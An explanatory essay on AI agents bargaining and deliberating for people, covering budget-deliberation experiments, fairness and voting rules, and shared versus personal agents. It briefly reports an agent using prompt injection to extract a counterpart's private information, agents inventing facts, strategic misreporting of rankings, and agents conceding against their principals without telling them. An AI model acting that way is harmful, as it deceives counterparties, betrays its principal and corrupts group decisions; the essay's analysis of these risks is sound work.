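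*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) measured influence on a group decision by comparing what each person wanted with what the group decided, since there is no price to show who did well. The people in this experiment were personas, or simulated people described in text. Each agent interviewed its persona and then joined four other agents to divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy. On education, for instance, the priorities were equal access to AI tools, learning without AI, safety at school, and lessons on how AI works. After each round of messages, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafted a budget, and its last draft was the decision.

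The researchers first tried 1,000 discussions that ended in written rules, but the personas were too easily satisfied. A budget forces disagreement, because more money for one priority leaves less for the others.

The measure of influence is

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the gaps between the persona's shares and the group's shares)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi divide their building's maintenance budget in the same way.

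| | Roof | Heating | Garden | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| The group decides | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Gap | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so Ana's score is 80. The formula halves the sum because every misplaced percentage point is counted twice, once where it is missing and once where it ended up. If her agent had persuaded the group to move another 5 points from the garden to the roof, she would have scored 85.

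A high score doesn't prove that Ana's agent had any influence, since Ben and Chi might have wanted nearly the same budget anyway. So the researchers assigned six factors at random and compared average scores:

- the length of the agent's messages, from about 5 to 100 words
- how cooperative it was, from 1 to 10
- how analytical it was, from emotional appeals at 1 to step-by-step arguments at 10
- whether it stated its persona's preferred percentages, exaggerated them or gave no numbers
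- its place in the speaking order
- the model it ran on

The analysis covers 5,947 of the 6,000 deliberations started, leaving out 53 in which a model refused to discuss biological research. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later. Being more analytical made no significant difference. Among the five models, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, while those on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had about equal influence.

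The researchers then ran another 6,000 deliberations in which all the agents used models from Google's Gemini family. The same factors mattered, and the table gives the size of each effect in this second experiment. The figures in the first two rows are the measured effect per word or per point multiplied by the whole range.

| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
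| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating the persona's numbers instead of none | 2.5 |
| Exaggerating the numbers instead of giving none | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

These gains are substantial compared with the benefit of taking part at all. On average, a persona's preferred budget had a similarity of 75.0 to its own group's decision and 68.8 to other groups' decisions on the same topic. Having an agent take part therefore raised that similarity by about 6.2 points, and telling the agent to write at length could add more than half that amount.

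The results depend heavily on the Policy Writer, which was always the same Gemini model. Its instructions were to make real changes in each revision, usually moving at least one priority by ten points or more. This may have rewarded agents that kept pressing for changes. A human chair might get tired of an agent that writes 100 words every time and refuses to compromise.

### Why bargaining instructions mattered in only one study

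Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to be nice to their colleagues. Others asked for tough agents, including one who wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Adjusted for asking price, the advantage was about $1 and no longer significant.

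Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, found that an instruction to cooperate less increased influence. Neither study tested why the results differ, so what follows is inference.

Part of the explanation could be statistical. Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned instructions to nearly 30,000 simulated agents. Anthropic had 69 people who chose their own instructions, and Claude read the interviews to judge which ones were aggressive. A small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, gives this idea some support. The researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*, agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, but the choice of model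 mattered more than the instructions.

The tasks also differ in whether participants can leave. In a market, a buyer who dislikes a pushy agent can go to another seller, so a tough agent may get a better price on some deals and lose others altogether. In the budget discussions, no agent could leave, and the Policy Writer had to produce a budget that reflected everyone's messages, so an agent lost almost nothing by being stubborn. If the other four could have outvoted it, cooperating less might have backfired.

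The prices an agent names may matter more than its tone in both settings. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave bargaining agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it well but did not reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. The ruby fits this pattern, since Opus opened at $60 and Haiku at $40. Ben can change where the bargaining starts by telling his agent to ask for $80, but telling it to drive a hard bargain may change little except its manner. Higher asking prices may have helped the aggressive sellers, although they may also have had better things to sell.

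The studies also seem to disagree about whether the model or the instructions matter more, but neither shows which matters more in general, because each compared a different range of models. Anthropic compared its largest model with its smallest, while the five Gemini models differed much less in influence.

### How hard an agent may press

If an agent gains by cooperating less, every principal has a reason to ask for an uncooperative agent. If they all do, presumably the advantage disappears and the group finds it harder to agree. Anthis and colleagues set each agent's cooperativeness separately, so they did not compare all-uncooperative groups with all-cooperative ones.

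An agent that holds out for a larger share can also leave both principals with less, because delay reduces the gains from a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over simulated supply contracts in which each side had private information. They reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time but took about three rounds, whereas ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average. After subtracting losses from delay, the models achieved 66 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 96 per cent for the rational bargainers.

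Anthropic has been asking law firms how they stay loyal to a client without overriding the counterparty's interests, a question that *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) raises about machines. People familiar with the work told the *Financial Times* that the company is studying norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. The company has also considered having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

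Keeping a secret is the easiest tactic to defend. A woman selling her car is entitled to an agent that doesn't reveal her lowest price. The buyer can still make offers and judge the car.

Exaggerating is harder to judge. In the budget experiment, a persona who wanted 60 per cent for a priority and saw 40 per cent in the draft would tell its agent to demand 100. People often do this when they haggle, and the other side doesn't expect an opening price to be sincere. But a group can't weigh everyone's interests fairly without knowing them. Whether exaggerating helps also depends on the rule for combining preferences. Suppose the owners average their preferred payments into the repair fund, and Ben and Chi want $20 and $70. If Ana honestly says $40, the result is $43.30. If she says $30, the result is the $40 she wanted.

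In the main experiment, however, agents gained more influence by giving accurate numbers than by exaggerating them, and in the Gemini experiment the two approaches did about equally well. This suggests that people might lose very little from a ban on exaggeration, at least when a model like the Policy Writer drafts the decision. The comparison is imperfect because the exaggerating agents were told to wait for the first draft before asking for more, so they may have lost some influence in the first round.

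Inventing facts is different, because the counterparty may rely on them. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. That was harmless, but an agent that invents a house move could also invent a rival buyer, and the other side would pay more as a result. Loyalty to Ben doesn't require this, since his agent, like a lawyer, can press his case hard without making up evidence.

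Some tactics are attacks on the other agent. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job contracts and leases. 凤凰网 reports that in one of them, an agent used prompt injection to try to make its counterpart reveal private information. Prompt injection deprives the other person of a representative, so even people who think an agent should be very partisan should rule it out. It is less clear what to do about an agent that asks for the lowest acceptable price because weak agents tend to answer. A human buyer may ask the same question, and the better fix is probably to give the other person an agent that won't answer it.

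An agent can also push too little for its principal's interests. In Project Swap, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This was kind to the others, but the agents' own principals bore the loss. A Project Deal participant who had asked for a friendly agent could hardly object to such a concession, but someone who had asked for the best available book could. The agent should at least tell its principal what it gave up and why.

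### People with no agent

Vaccaro thinks capable agents could help people who never had the time to learn to negotiate or the money to hire someone. They could also strengthen existing advantages, if the people with the most resources are the main users of the best agents. Both could happen at once, so Ben could do better than he does now and still fall further behind the people he deals with.

These experiments don't show how someone without an agent would fare in a market full of them, because Project Deal gave everyone an agent. A weak agent may well be better than none. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, who study agents in digital markets, describe using an agent as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort the agent saves. For Ben, selling his bicycle for $38 may be better than leaving it in the hallway because he can't face writing the advert.

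There is some evidence on how much people lose by being absent from a group decision. In the 1,000 discussions that ended in written rules, personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time, and in the policy of a group they hadn't been in 69 per cent of the time. Absent people often get what they want because somebody else asked for it, but this is much less likely for people with unusual interests. For instance, none of the three owners has a reason to ask for quiet mornings for Chi's tenant.

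Speaking for oneself doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a later experiment with 746 people, one participant who joined the agents' discussion directly found it difficult to keep up. An agent can read and answer a long message in seconds. If the tenant types her own replies, the others may have moved on before she finishes, unless the rules make them wait.

### What might narrow the gap

Researchers have tried parts of several remedies, but mostly as features of their experiments and not as remedies.

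| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The same model for everyone | Two of Anthropic's four markets had this, but its main comparisons concern the mixed markets |
| Equal turns | Anthis and colleagues gave each agent one message per round, and length and order still affected influence |
| Speaking budgets | Untested |
| Hidden identities | Anthis and colleagues used aliases throughout, with no comparison group |
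| Reports comparing users' results | Untested as a remedy |

Giving everyone the same model would remove gaps like the one Anthropic found between Opus and Haiku, but other gaps would remain. When all the agents ran on similar Gemini models, longer messages and stated numbers still brought more influence, so the advantage would shift to people who know how to instruct an agent. People who tell their agents more about themselves would also have an advantage. In Project Swap, the agents traded well but often lacked information about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

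A town that uses agents to discuss its budget could give every resident the same model with standard instructions. Equal agents are much harder to ensure in private dealings, because nobody can stop a rich buyer from using a better agent, just as nobody can stop them from hiring a better lawyer. It is more realistic to raise the minimum quality of agent available to everyone, and public access to computing power is one way to do that.

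Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, which would let each agent speak up to a set number of times, such as ten, whenever it chose. Without a word limit, though, an agent could still talk at any length each time. And since later speakers have more influence, agents might all save their turns for the end. A word limit and a rotating order would deal more directly with the effects the researchers measured. Even a word limit has a drawback, because Ana sleeps under the leak and may have good reason to say more about the roof than Chi does.

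Aliases can hide a person's gender or status, which often affect who gets listened to in human groups, but they don't hide an agent's skill. The participants in Project Deal didn't know which model anyone had, and the Opus users still did better. Concealing the model might protect Ben from a seller whose agent raises its price whenever it detects a weak opponent, but it would also keep Ben from learning that he is outmatched. The provider could tell Ben, but not the seller, how his agent compares with others.

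The last remedy in the table seems the most useful because individuals can't see the gap themselves. A provider with a million users could compare what people with its free and paid models get for similar goods. The comparison would need care, since people who pay for an agent may also own better goods, such as better bicycles. Anthropic avoided this problem by assigning models at random and selling the same goods several times. A provider could similarly rerun a sample of past negotiations with each of its models, as Anthropic did in Project Swap. It would have to simulate the other side's agents, though, and keep their principals' limits secret.

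Ben might then learn that the stronger model usually gets about $60 for a bicycle like his. His provider would probably be glad to tell him, because it could use that price to sell him the upgrade. The provider would have less reason to publish how much its poorer users lose on average, so a regulator or an independent auditor would probably have to ask for that figure.

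## Combining several people's interests in one decision

Even if Ana, Ben and Chi had equally capable agents, the three owners would still want different things, and their building can have only one roof. They could let three loyal agents argue over the decision, or all confide in one impartial agent and let it propose one. Either arrangement needs some way to settle how much each owner's interests count.

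### One shared agent or one for each person

A shared agent can find deals that separate agents might miss. Suppose Ben could afford a new roof if someone lent him the money, and Ana would be willing to lend it. Their separate agents may never discover this, because each has a reason to hide what its principal can pay. An agent they both trusted would have both facts. Sharing an agent would also prevent either of them from gaining an advantage by having a better one.

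*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared direct bargaining with mediation in a trading game. Two agents held different goods and valued them differently. In one version they bargained directly, each for its own gain. In the other, a third copy of the same model proposed a trade to maximise their combined gain, and each agent privately accepted or rejected it. When this mediator knew both sides' exact valuations, it came close to the largest possible gain. When it knew little about those valuations, direct bargaining did better, because the agents could learn about each other as they talked.

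Giving the exact valuations to the bargaining agents themselves had mixed effects. In the main experiment, pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 97.7 per cent of the possible gains when each knew only how the other ranked the goods, but 90.8 per cent when each knew the exact values. With exact values, they made more counteroffers that won a larger share of a smaller total. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents improved with exact values, from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. The mediator test covered only four models and 30 markets. The mediator also had a different goal from the bargainers, so better information can't explain the whole difference between their results. But the test suggests that a shared agent is most useful when people tell it things they wouldn't tell each other.

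People who share an agent would need it to keep each person's secrets and remember who wants what. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models as assistants to several simulated colleagues at once. Most models learn from conversations with a single user, and the software that runs them typically presents everyone's messages as if one user had sent them all.

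When the colleagues' requests conflicted, nearly all the models carried out the right ones less accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62. In another test, the models had to keep confidential information from people who had no right to it, some of whom lied about their authority. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. The best model at scheduling meetings, GLM-5.3, found a time that suited all the required people in 80.1 per cent of cases.

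The benchmark has correct answers because it specifies who outranks whom. Ana, Ben and Chi are equals, so a model could pass every test and still have no good way to choose among them.

The main argument for separate agents is that each person has an agent on their side. If a shared agent proposes that Ben pay $8,000, nobody has the job of objecting for him. He also can't easily tell whether the agent overlooked his lack of savings or gave it little weight.

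People seem to like having their own agent. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people take part in budget decisions in different ways. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and argued for them in a group. In another, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and those of four simulated people. Participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 with their own agent and 6.1 with the single AI, and rated the procedure with their own agent as fairer. But those who preferred the single AI tended to call it clear and easy, and one participant felt that their own agent had been "steamrolled".

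However, people can feel included without having any more say. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied 879 people who divided real donations between charities in groups of three. Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mostly because the discussions felt more inclusive. But the facilitator didn't significantly improve agreement, and no measure showed that people took part more equally.

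Passing on a minority's view doesn't guarantee that the minority will be satisfied either. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members' ratings of satisfaction and fairness fell slightly when one version of an AI assistant anonymously relayed their objections to the group. One participant doubted that the AI changed either the pressure on juniors or the seniors' opinions.

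A group can still achieve joint gains when its members use separate agents. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people negotiating in groups created more total value when they could hand the negotiation to an AI delegate. People preferred having an AI adviser, but an AI that only advised or coached them did not increase total value, partly because they altered or rejected its proposals.

The two arrangements overlap in practice. In the budget experiment, personal agents argued, but a single neutral model wrote the budget. The owners could likewise have three agents speak for them and use one published rule to combine the agents' reports. This would give each owner an advocate and, if the rule is good, keep the best advocate from deciding the outcome.

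### Three rules, three decisions

Suppose the owners are considering three plans. In plan A, they buy the new roof now and Chi pays most of the bill. In plan B, they buy it now and Chi pays somewhat more than the others. In plan C, they save for two years and then split the cost equally. Each agent scores the plans from 0 to 10, where 0 means no better than no deal.

Three common rules would combine the scores differently:

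- The greatest-total rule adds up the scores for each plan and chooses the largest sum.
- The greatest-product rule multiplies them and chooses the largest product. It is also called the Nash rule, after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it for bargaining in 1950.
- The worst-off rule chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest.

In the table, bold marks the winner under each rule.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total | Product | Lowest score |
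|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | **19** | 81 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | **192** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

Under the greatest-total rule, Chi gets a very bad result because Ana and Ben gain more than he loses. Under the worst-off rule, nobody scores below 5, even though plan B would make Ana much happier and Chi only slightly less happy. The product rule falls between these two because low scores strongly affect a product. Raising Chi's score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising Ana's from 8 to 9 increases it by only an eighth.

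Now suppose Chi's agent multiplies all his scores by ten.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 | 810 | **9** |
| B | 8 | 6 | 40 | 54 | **1,920** | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 50 | **60** | 1,250 | 5 |

Chi still likes C best and A least, but the total rule now selects C and the worst-off rule selects A. The worst-off rule selects A because Chi now appears so well off that only Ana or Ben can count as worst off. The product rule still selects B, because every plan's product has grown by the same factor.

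An agent that wants to sway the decision has a reason to exaggerate how much its principal cares if the total rule is used, or how badly off its principal is if the worst-off rule is used. But Chi's larger numbers might be true. He may need the rent from his flat to pay for his mother's care, so the decision might really matter ten times as much to him. There is no agreed way to measure this. Using the total rule requires comparing how much a change matters to different people, while the worst-off rule requires comparing how well off they are.

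The product rule avoids both comparisons, but its result depends on where each person's zero is set. If Chi's agent adds 10 to all his scores instead of multiplying them, the rule switches to plan A (891, against 672 for B and 375 for C). The usual solution is to set each person's zero at what they would have without a deal. But this makes the rule give less weight to which plan Ana prefers, because her ceiling leaks until the owners agree, so any plan is far better for her than none.

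### Fixing the scale, and who does the sums

A group could put everyone's scores on the same scale, but different ways of doing this can lead to different choices. If each owner divides 100 points between the plans in proportion to their original scores, B has the greatest total, with about 106 points against 98 for C and 96 for A. If each owner's favourite plan counts as 1 and their least favourite as 0, A has the greatest total, with 2 points against 1.75 for B and 1 for C. Both methods cancel Chi's multiplication by ten, but they also assume that the decision matters equally to everyone, which may be wrong.

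A common scale doesn't prevent smaller lies either. On the original scale from 0 to 10, each of these would work if the others stayed honest:

| Rule | False score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | Chi gives C 10 instead of 5 | C wins with 20, and Chi gets his favourite |
| Greatest product | Chi gives B 2 instead of 4 | B's product falls to 96, so C wins |
| Worst-off | Ana gives C 3 instead of 5 | B wins, which Ana really scores at 8 |

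The choice of rule also affects which private deals count as good. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $60. At any price between these, the two gains add up to $20, so the total rule rates all those prices equally. Multiplying the gains gives 100 at a price of $50 (10 × 10) but only 36 at $58 (18 × 2), so the product rule favours an even split.

Erdogan and colleagues used a version of this product to score how evenly bargains shared the gains, with 1 for an even split. In negotiations of up to six messages, pairs of Grok 4.7 agents agreed 80 per cent of the time when they knew only whether a profitable deal existed. When they knew each other's exact limits, they always agreed, but the average score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

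Telling a language model only to be fair leaves the choice of fairness rule to the model. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that models divided resources in ways that did not match people's preferences. The models also failed to use money to reduce inequality, for instance by having someone who gets the better item compensate the others. Some gave very different answers when choosing from a list of divisions instead of proposing their own.

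Models can also make mistakes when they apply a rule. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), language models became less accurate once there were about 100 ratings, such as 20 people rating five options. Newer models may well do better, but an ordinary program can add and multiply without error. With a program, Ben can also check the result himself if he knows the scores and the formula.

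### Deciding from rankings

Rankings avoid the problem of scale. Ana and Ben both rank the plans A, B, C, while Chi ranks them C, B, A. Multiplying Chi's scores by ten doesn't change these rankings. But plan A now beats each of the others by two votes to one, and a rule that uses only the rankings can't account for the fact that Chi would hate plan A or that Ana would be almost as happy with B.

Rankings can also go round in a circle. Suppose a larger building has nine owners, whose agents rank three projects.

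| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Roof | Heating | Garden |
| 3 | Garden | Roof | Heating |
| 2 | Heating | Garden | Roof |

The roof beats the heating by 7 to 2, the heating beats the garden by 6 to 3, and the garden beats the roof by 5 to 4, so every project loses to another.

The Schulze method settles this by also counting indirect wins, where a chain of wins is only as strong as its weakest win. The garden beats the roof directly with 5 votes. But the roof beats the heating with 7 and the heating beats the garden with 6, so the roof has an indirect win over the garden with a strength of 6. Because 6 is more than 5, the roof ranks above the garden. It also ranks above the heating, so it wins.

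*Habermolt*, the platform where agents debate for their users, chooses its joint statements this way. Agents can add a new statement at any time, and the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents have considered it.

### What no voting rule can do

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method like this has to give something up. If there are at least two people and three options, no rule for turning their individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

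- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the group's.

The Schulze method breaks the third condition. If the heating contractor goes out of business, only the roof and the garden remain, and the garden wins by 5 to 4. Nobody has changed their mind about either project, yet removing a losing option has changed the winner.

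Arrow's theorem shows that no ranking rule has all four properties, so a group has to choose which one it can do without. This doesn't mean that groups can't decide fairly. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use scores, such as the greatest-total rule. Scores include information that rankings leave out, but using them brings back the problem of comparing Chi's numbers with Ana's.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a second theorem, about rules that choose a single winner from people's rankings, without any randomness. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, any such rule either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards someone for misreporting their ranking.

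Among the nine owners, for example, the two whose first choice is the heating get the roof, their last choice. If their agents both falsely rank the garden first and the heating second, the garden beats each of the other projects by 5 to 4, and the two owners get their second choice. One agent acting alone could produce a tie between the roof and the garden.

People rarely vote strategically, because they would have to know how everyone else was voting and work out the consequences. An agent could do the calculation in seconds, and *Habermolt* shows how the agents have ranked the statements, which is most of the information an agent would need. The platform instructs agents to rank statements by how well they fit their users' values, and relies on them to follow this instruction. An agent instructed only to get its principal the best result would have a reason to lie. Agents that serve their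 principals well could therefore make group decisions less reliable, unless the group's rules or the agents' duties require honest rankings.

Some decision rules give people no reason to misreport their preferences when those preferences have a simple structure. If the three owners set their monthly repair payment at the median of their proposals, and each prefers a payment closer to the amount they want, none of them can gain by misreporting that amount. For example, if Ana wants $40 and the others propose $70 and $80, any proposal from her up to $70 leaves the payment at $70, and a higher one moves it further from what she wants.

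Taking the median can leave a minority with nothing, though. Suppose two owners want to spend the whole maintenance budget on the roof and the third wants to spend it all on the garden. The median gives the roof 100 per cent. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) deals with this by adding fixed artificial votes, called phantoms, before taking the median. With phantoms at 0, 33, 67 and 100 per cent, the median of all seven figures gives the roof 67 per cent and leaves 33 per cent for the garden. Exaggerating still doesn't help, because the owners who want more for the roof are already above the median, and asking for even more wouldn't move it.

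### When people tell their agents too little

People can also affect a decision by giving their agents incomplete information. Chen and colleagues modeled a decision that averages two agents' reports. They worked out how much people would choose to tell their agents, but not whether people would choose to use one. In this model, telling an agent more takes more effort, and telling it everything would take infinite effort. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference with as little effort as possible.

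Suppose only Ana and Ben are setting a monthly payment, and both agents lean towards $50 when they have little information about the person they represent. The table shows the point at which neither person can do better by changing only what they tell their own agent. It uses the effort function from the paper's simulations, with $10 as one unit.

| What they want | Share each reveals | What the agents report | Payment | Payment without agents |
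|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want $80 | 67% | $70 and $70 | $70 | $80 |
| Ana wants $80, Ben $20 | 89% | $77 and $23 | $50 | $50 |

When Ana and Ben agree, each leaves the other to explain some of what they want to the agent, and the payment ends up $10 below what they both want. When they disagree, each tells the agent more to stop the other from moving the payment away from the amount they prefer, and the errors cancel out.

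The agents' advantage is that they save people the effort of taking part. Chen and colleagues assume that people who speak for themselves express their preferences perfectly, at a fixed cost C each. Sending agents leaves the two people better off in total, or at least no worse off, when

C ≥ g² + (c₁ + c₂)/2

Here g is the gap between the agents' decision and the one people would have reached themselves, and c₁ and c₂ are the effort it takes to inform each of the two agents. In the first example, C has to be at least 2.1. In the second it has to be at least 2.2, because the extra work Ana and Ben put into explaining themselves outweighs the gain in accuracy.

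Judging by the model, agents are most useful for decisions that would take a lot of people's time. But the model probably makes both agents and meetings look better than they are. It assumes that people can hold information back but can't lie, even though averaging rewards anyone who exaggerates. It also assumes that people express themselves perfectly in a meeting, which many don't, especially if they are shy or the subject is technical.

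### Giving each view its share

A group can record its members' views in several statements instead of reducing them to one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that summarises many people's opinions in a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. A language model predicts how each person would rate a statement and writes new statements that a given number of people would probably like.

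The method aims at a property called balanced justified representation. Suppose there are n people and k statements. The list has this property if there is a way to assign every person to one statement, with n/k people for each (rounded up or down), so that no group meets all three of these conditions:

1. The group has at least n/k members.
2. There is some possible statement, on the list or not, that every member would rate at θ or higher.
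3. Every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

The threshold θ can be any rating. Suppose it is 5 out of 6, and 100 residents want five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. Suppose also that 20 tenants would all rate a statement about night-time noise at 5 or higher. If all 20 rate their assigned statements at 4 or lower, the list fails the guarantee. A group of 19 such tenants would be too small to have a claim. A group of 20 also has no claim if just one of them rates their assigned statement at 5, even if the other 19 are unhappy. The guarantee therefore protects large groups with a shared view, but not every person in them.

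To build the list, the method first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the process with the other 80. Fish and colleagues prove that this always produces a list with the property if the model's predictions are perfect and it always finds the best statement.

Real models make mistakes, so the researchers tested the method in August 2024 with GPT-4o. They asked 100 Americans about abortion and produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement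 captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

A simpler method, in which GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements in one go, did nearly as well, with a figure of 78. Matching people to the statements they like also raises both figures. The researchers then checked whether either list left out a group that would prefer a statement from the other. The largest such group had five people for the new method's list and nine for the simpler method's, and it would take 20 to violate the guarantee. But this check covered only ten statements, while the guarantee covers every statement anyone could write.

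For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest also letting participants vote on one another's statements. Participants would adopt the list only if these votes revealed no group that it had failed to represent. This would be a useful safeguard because it relies on people's own votes instead of the model's predictions.

In a follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a weaker guarantee for imperfect models. As the model's errors grow, a group has to be larger, or its members more dissatisfied, before the guarantee protects it. They also limited the total number of words in the list of statements. Suppose nine people hold one opinion, one person holds the opposite, and the limit is 100 words. Two ten-word statements would cover both opinions but make them look equally common. The stronger version of their rule would give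 the majority's opinion 90 words.

Towns can apply the same principle to money. If they fund the most popular projects, as many do, a majority can win nearly everything. The method of equal shares instead gives each voter an equal part of the budget, and a project goes ahead if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. If 40 of 100 residents want parks and the budget is $100,000, they control $40,000 even if the other 60 want only roads. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) cites a study in Zürich in which citizens saw this method as fairer than the usual one. Majumdar and colleagues warn that low turnout still affects the results with this method, particularly when fewer than half of the voters take part.

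Sharing works for a budget or a list of opinions because both can be divided. Ana, Ben and Chi have to choose one repair because they can't buy part of a roof. They could still split the costs proportionally or give Ben more say in the next decision.

### Joint statements that people recognise as their own

*Habermolt* also has to produce a single joint statement for each debate. Its developers wanted statements that users' agents would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten debates.

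In the platform's method, agents write and rank statements over several weeks, and the Schulze method picks the winner. In the simplest alternative, one language model reads all the opinions and writes a statement. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the statements. To measure representativeness, a judge read each agent's opinion and its profile of the user, then chose between the method's statement and one written by a single model from a basic prompt. The score is the share of comparisons the method won, so the basic prompt gets 0.50 by definition. The judges also rated how specific each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for something that reads like a law.

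| Method | Representativeness (GPT / Claude) | Specificity (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze picks | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model, basic prompt | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

The platform's method produced the most representative statements, but they were vague. The model told to be specific wrote less representative statements, though they were the most practical. This makes sense because people can agree more easily on a vague statement. All three owners would accept that they should keep the building in good repair at a fair cost to everyone, but Ben would reject a statement that commits each of them to $10,000.

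The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. GPT scored the specific statements far below the platform's, while Claude scored them almost as high (0.87 for the specific statements, 0.93 for the platform's). Several methods, including the last one in the table, produced fairly vague statements that the judges still scored low, so vagueness alone wasn't enough to make a statement representative.

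The judges assessed the statements using opinions that agents had written, and no users took part in the judging. Many of those opinions were suspiciously alike. If the similarity comes from the language model rather than the users, a joint statement could match nearly every agent's opinion and still not reflect what the users think. The platform's method also drew on weeks of activity, while the alternatives had a single round.

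The developers suggest having a model rewrite the top-ranked statement to be more specific. This could make it easier for a policymaker to act on, but the rewrite may add the details that people disagree about. If it changes "a fair cost to everyone" to $10,000 each, Ben's support for the first version is weak evidence that he supports the second, and his agent should ask him again.

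## Giving reasons to the people represented and affected

If the owners settle on the new roof and Ben gets a bill for $5,000, he might ask his agent why it gave up the patch. He might also ask everyone involved why he has to help pay for the roof when he has little in savings and it has never leaked on him.

Ben's agent owes him an answer to "Why did you concede this?" A good answer refers to his instructions, the other side's offers and what the agent expected to happen if it refused. It can mention his spending limit, because he already knows it.

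If Ben asks why his interest lost, he is asking about the decision, which his agent can't explain alone. The people who set up the procedure owe that explanation to everyone the decision affects, including Chi's tenant, who has no agent. Ana's agent can tell Ana that it held out for a new roof because she told it to. That reason is enough for Ana, but it doesn't justify anything to Ben, because he never agreed to do what Ana wants.

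### Reasons that other people can accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls assumed that free people will always disagree about religion and how to live. He argued that when they use state power over one another, they should offer reasons that they could reasonably expect others to accept as free and equal citizens. He called this public reason. A politician who believes that God forbids Sunday trading needs another argument for closing the shops, such as giving shop workers a shared day off. Rawls later allowed religious arguments into political debate as long as people also gave public reasons in due course.

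Rawls meant this for constitutional questions and basic justice, so a leaking roof is well outside its scope. It is better suited to agents that help set public policy. Even there, it only excludes some reasons and doesn't rank the rest. Ana's damp bedroom and Ben's debt would both be acceptable reasons.

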